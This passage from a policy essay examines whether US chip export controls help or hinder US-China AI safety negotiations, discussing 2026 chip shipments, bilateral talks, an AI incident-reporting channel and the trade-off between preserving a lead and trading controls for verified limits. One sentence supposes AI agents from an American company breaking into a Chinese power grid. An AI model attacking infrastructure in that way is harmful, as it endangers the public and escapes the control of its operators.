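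On this view, Washington should ease its chip controls to show that it isn't using safety to hold China back. But Beijing could take the chips and promise nothing. Business Standard reports that the Trump administration approved shipments of nearly 900,000 advanced AI chips for Chinese companies between December 2025 and May 2026. Beijing kept most of the H200s out and accepted no known limits on its own AI, but Washington hadn't asked for any in return, so this was a weak test of whether Beijing would reciprocate.

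### Why a shortage might bring China to the table

Supporters of controls expect them to make cooperation more likely. They argue that China has little reason to accept limits on its AI while it is catching up and can get the chips it needs. If it is well behind and short of compute, America can offer chips in return for limits that inspectors can check. China would also have less to lose from a joint slowdown if it no longer expected to win the race. Rob Wiblin of 80,000 Hours values the controls partly for this reason, as do Fist and colleagues at the Institute for Progress.

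Garcia Herrero's comments support part of this argument. She says that China "needs to stop this spiral of additional export controls" and that its officials should negotiate "night and day" with the friendlier parts of Trump's team. Delays at Tencent and Moonshot suggest why China would value relief from the controls. But Beijing could offer minerals or farm purchases in exchange, without discussing AI safety.

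Chatham House doubts that chips are worth so much in negotiations. Smuggling weakens the controls, and Chinese developers keep finding ways to do more with less computing power. Beijing's refusal of most H200s also weakens America's bargaining position. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent spoke of a "paucity of orders" from China, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. Offering more H200s would therefore gain the US very little. Newer chips, or permission to rent them abroad, would probably interest Beijing more.

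### The talks since September 2026

The record so far doesn't fit well with either of two predictions about how China will act in AI talks when Washington tightens its controls. China should pull back from the talks if trust matters most, or come to them with something to offer if leverage does.

The two governments discussed AI in May 2024, when broad chip controls were already in force, and again in September 2026. UDN reports that Bessent and the Chinese vice-premier He Lifeng led the September meeting. A few days later, Trump and Xi agreed to hold regular talks and set up a channel for reporting AI incidents. The agreement came within weeks of the American intelligence advisory accusing six Chinese companies of distillation. China nevertheless called the dialogue an "important pathway" for advancing AI, according to The Express Tribune's *China says dialogue with US ‘important pathway’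 for advancing AI* (2026).

The incident channel could be useful even if nobody slows down. If AI agents from an American company broke into a Chinese power grid, Beijing would need to know quickly whether the attack was deliberate. But The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* quotes the investor Stephen Wu asking how the text defines an incident and who will be at each end of the channel. The same article reports that Bessent wanted the next talks to cover how each country tests advanced models before release.

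Trump and Xi still met in Shenzhen three days after the November chip rule. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed to keep humans involved in any military decisions that use AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that this agreement doesn't appear in any written statement from the talks. At the summit, Trump rejected "any form of globalist regulation" of AI.

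UDN reported that the next round would take place on 27 November, but it is unclear whether it did. Guo Shan of Hutong Research told CNA that safety talks had probably become less likely since the Nvidia scandal, because China could see an internal fight in Washington and didn't know whom to talk to.

China has kept talking despite the controls, which counts against the claim that it will cooperate only after Washington lifts them. But it hasn't offered to limit its AI development either, which people who see the controls as leverage would hope for. Hotlines and exchanges about testing require both sides to give up very little. A better test would be whether Beijing offers a bigger concession once its companies lose their rented chips in February.

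Chan thinks Trump's confidence that America is ahead "gives him more leeway" to approve talks. If he is right, this favours the plan to buy time, because a larger lead might make Washington more willing to talk, whatever its effect on Beijing. Chan still considers an arms-control treaty for AI "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future".

### Keeping a control or trading it

A control can't protect the American lead after Washington has lifted it in a deal, and it gives Washington no bargaining power if China believes Washington will never lift it. The plan to buy time needs controls to protect the lead, while a negotiated slowdown needs them as bargaining power.

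Trading away the cutoff makes sense if China slows down enough in return. If America is at half speed with a seven-month starting lead, and the cutoff is worth six months, the trade breaks even when China slows down by about 23%. A smaller slowdown would leave America with less time than the cutoff gave it. The calculation also assumes that China keeps its word. If China took the chips and then went back to full speed, America would have lost the six months and gained nothing.

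Washington could reduce that risk by offering rented computing power instead of chips, which it couldn't take back. For example, it could keep its controls on chipmaking equipment and advanced chips but let Chinese companies rent Blackwell chips in inspected data centers in Johor. The contracts could limit how many chips a customer uses for a single training run, and the operator could check this from its own records. If China broke the agreement, Washington would end the rentals.

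That would cover only the chips abroad, and inspectors would still need a way to check what Chinese laboratories do with the chips they have at home. Beijing might also refuse to let its best companies depend on data centers that Washington can shut them out of. And the offer will lose value as Chinese chip production grows, so America can't count on using the lead for several years and then trading away the controls for as large a concession as it could get now.

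Washington's behaviour makes any offer less convincing. In 2025 it gave up its rule on subsidiaries in exchange for a tariff truce and rare earths, and the deal included no limits on AI. In November 2026 Trump suggested that China might be able to buy Blackwell chips in two or three years anyway, according to CNA. If Beijing believes him, it has less reason to make concessions to get them now.

Congress may choose to keep the US lead as a buffer. One version of the defence bill would permanently ban sales and rentals of the most advanced chips to China. This would stop a president from trading the lead for soybean purchases, but also from trading it for verified limits on Chinese AI, unless Congress changed the law again.
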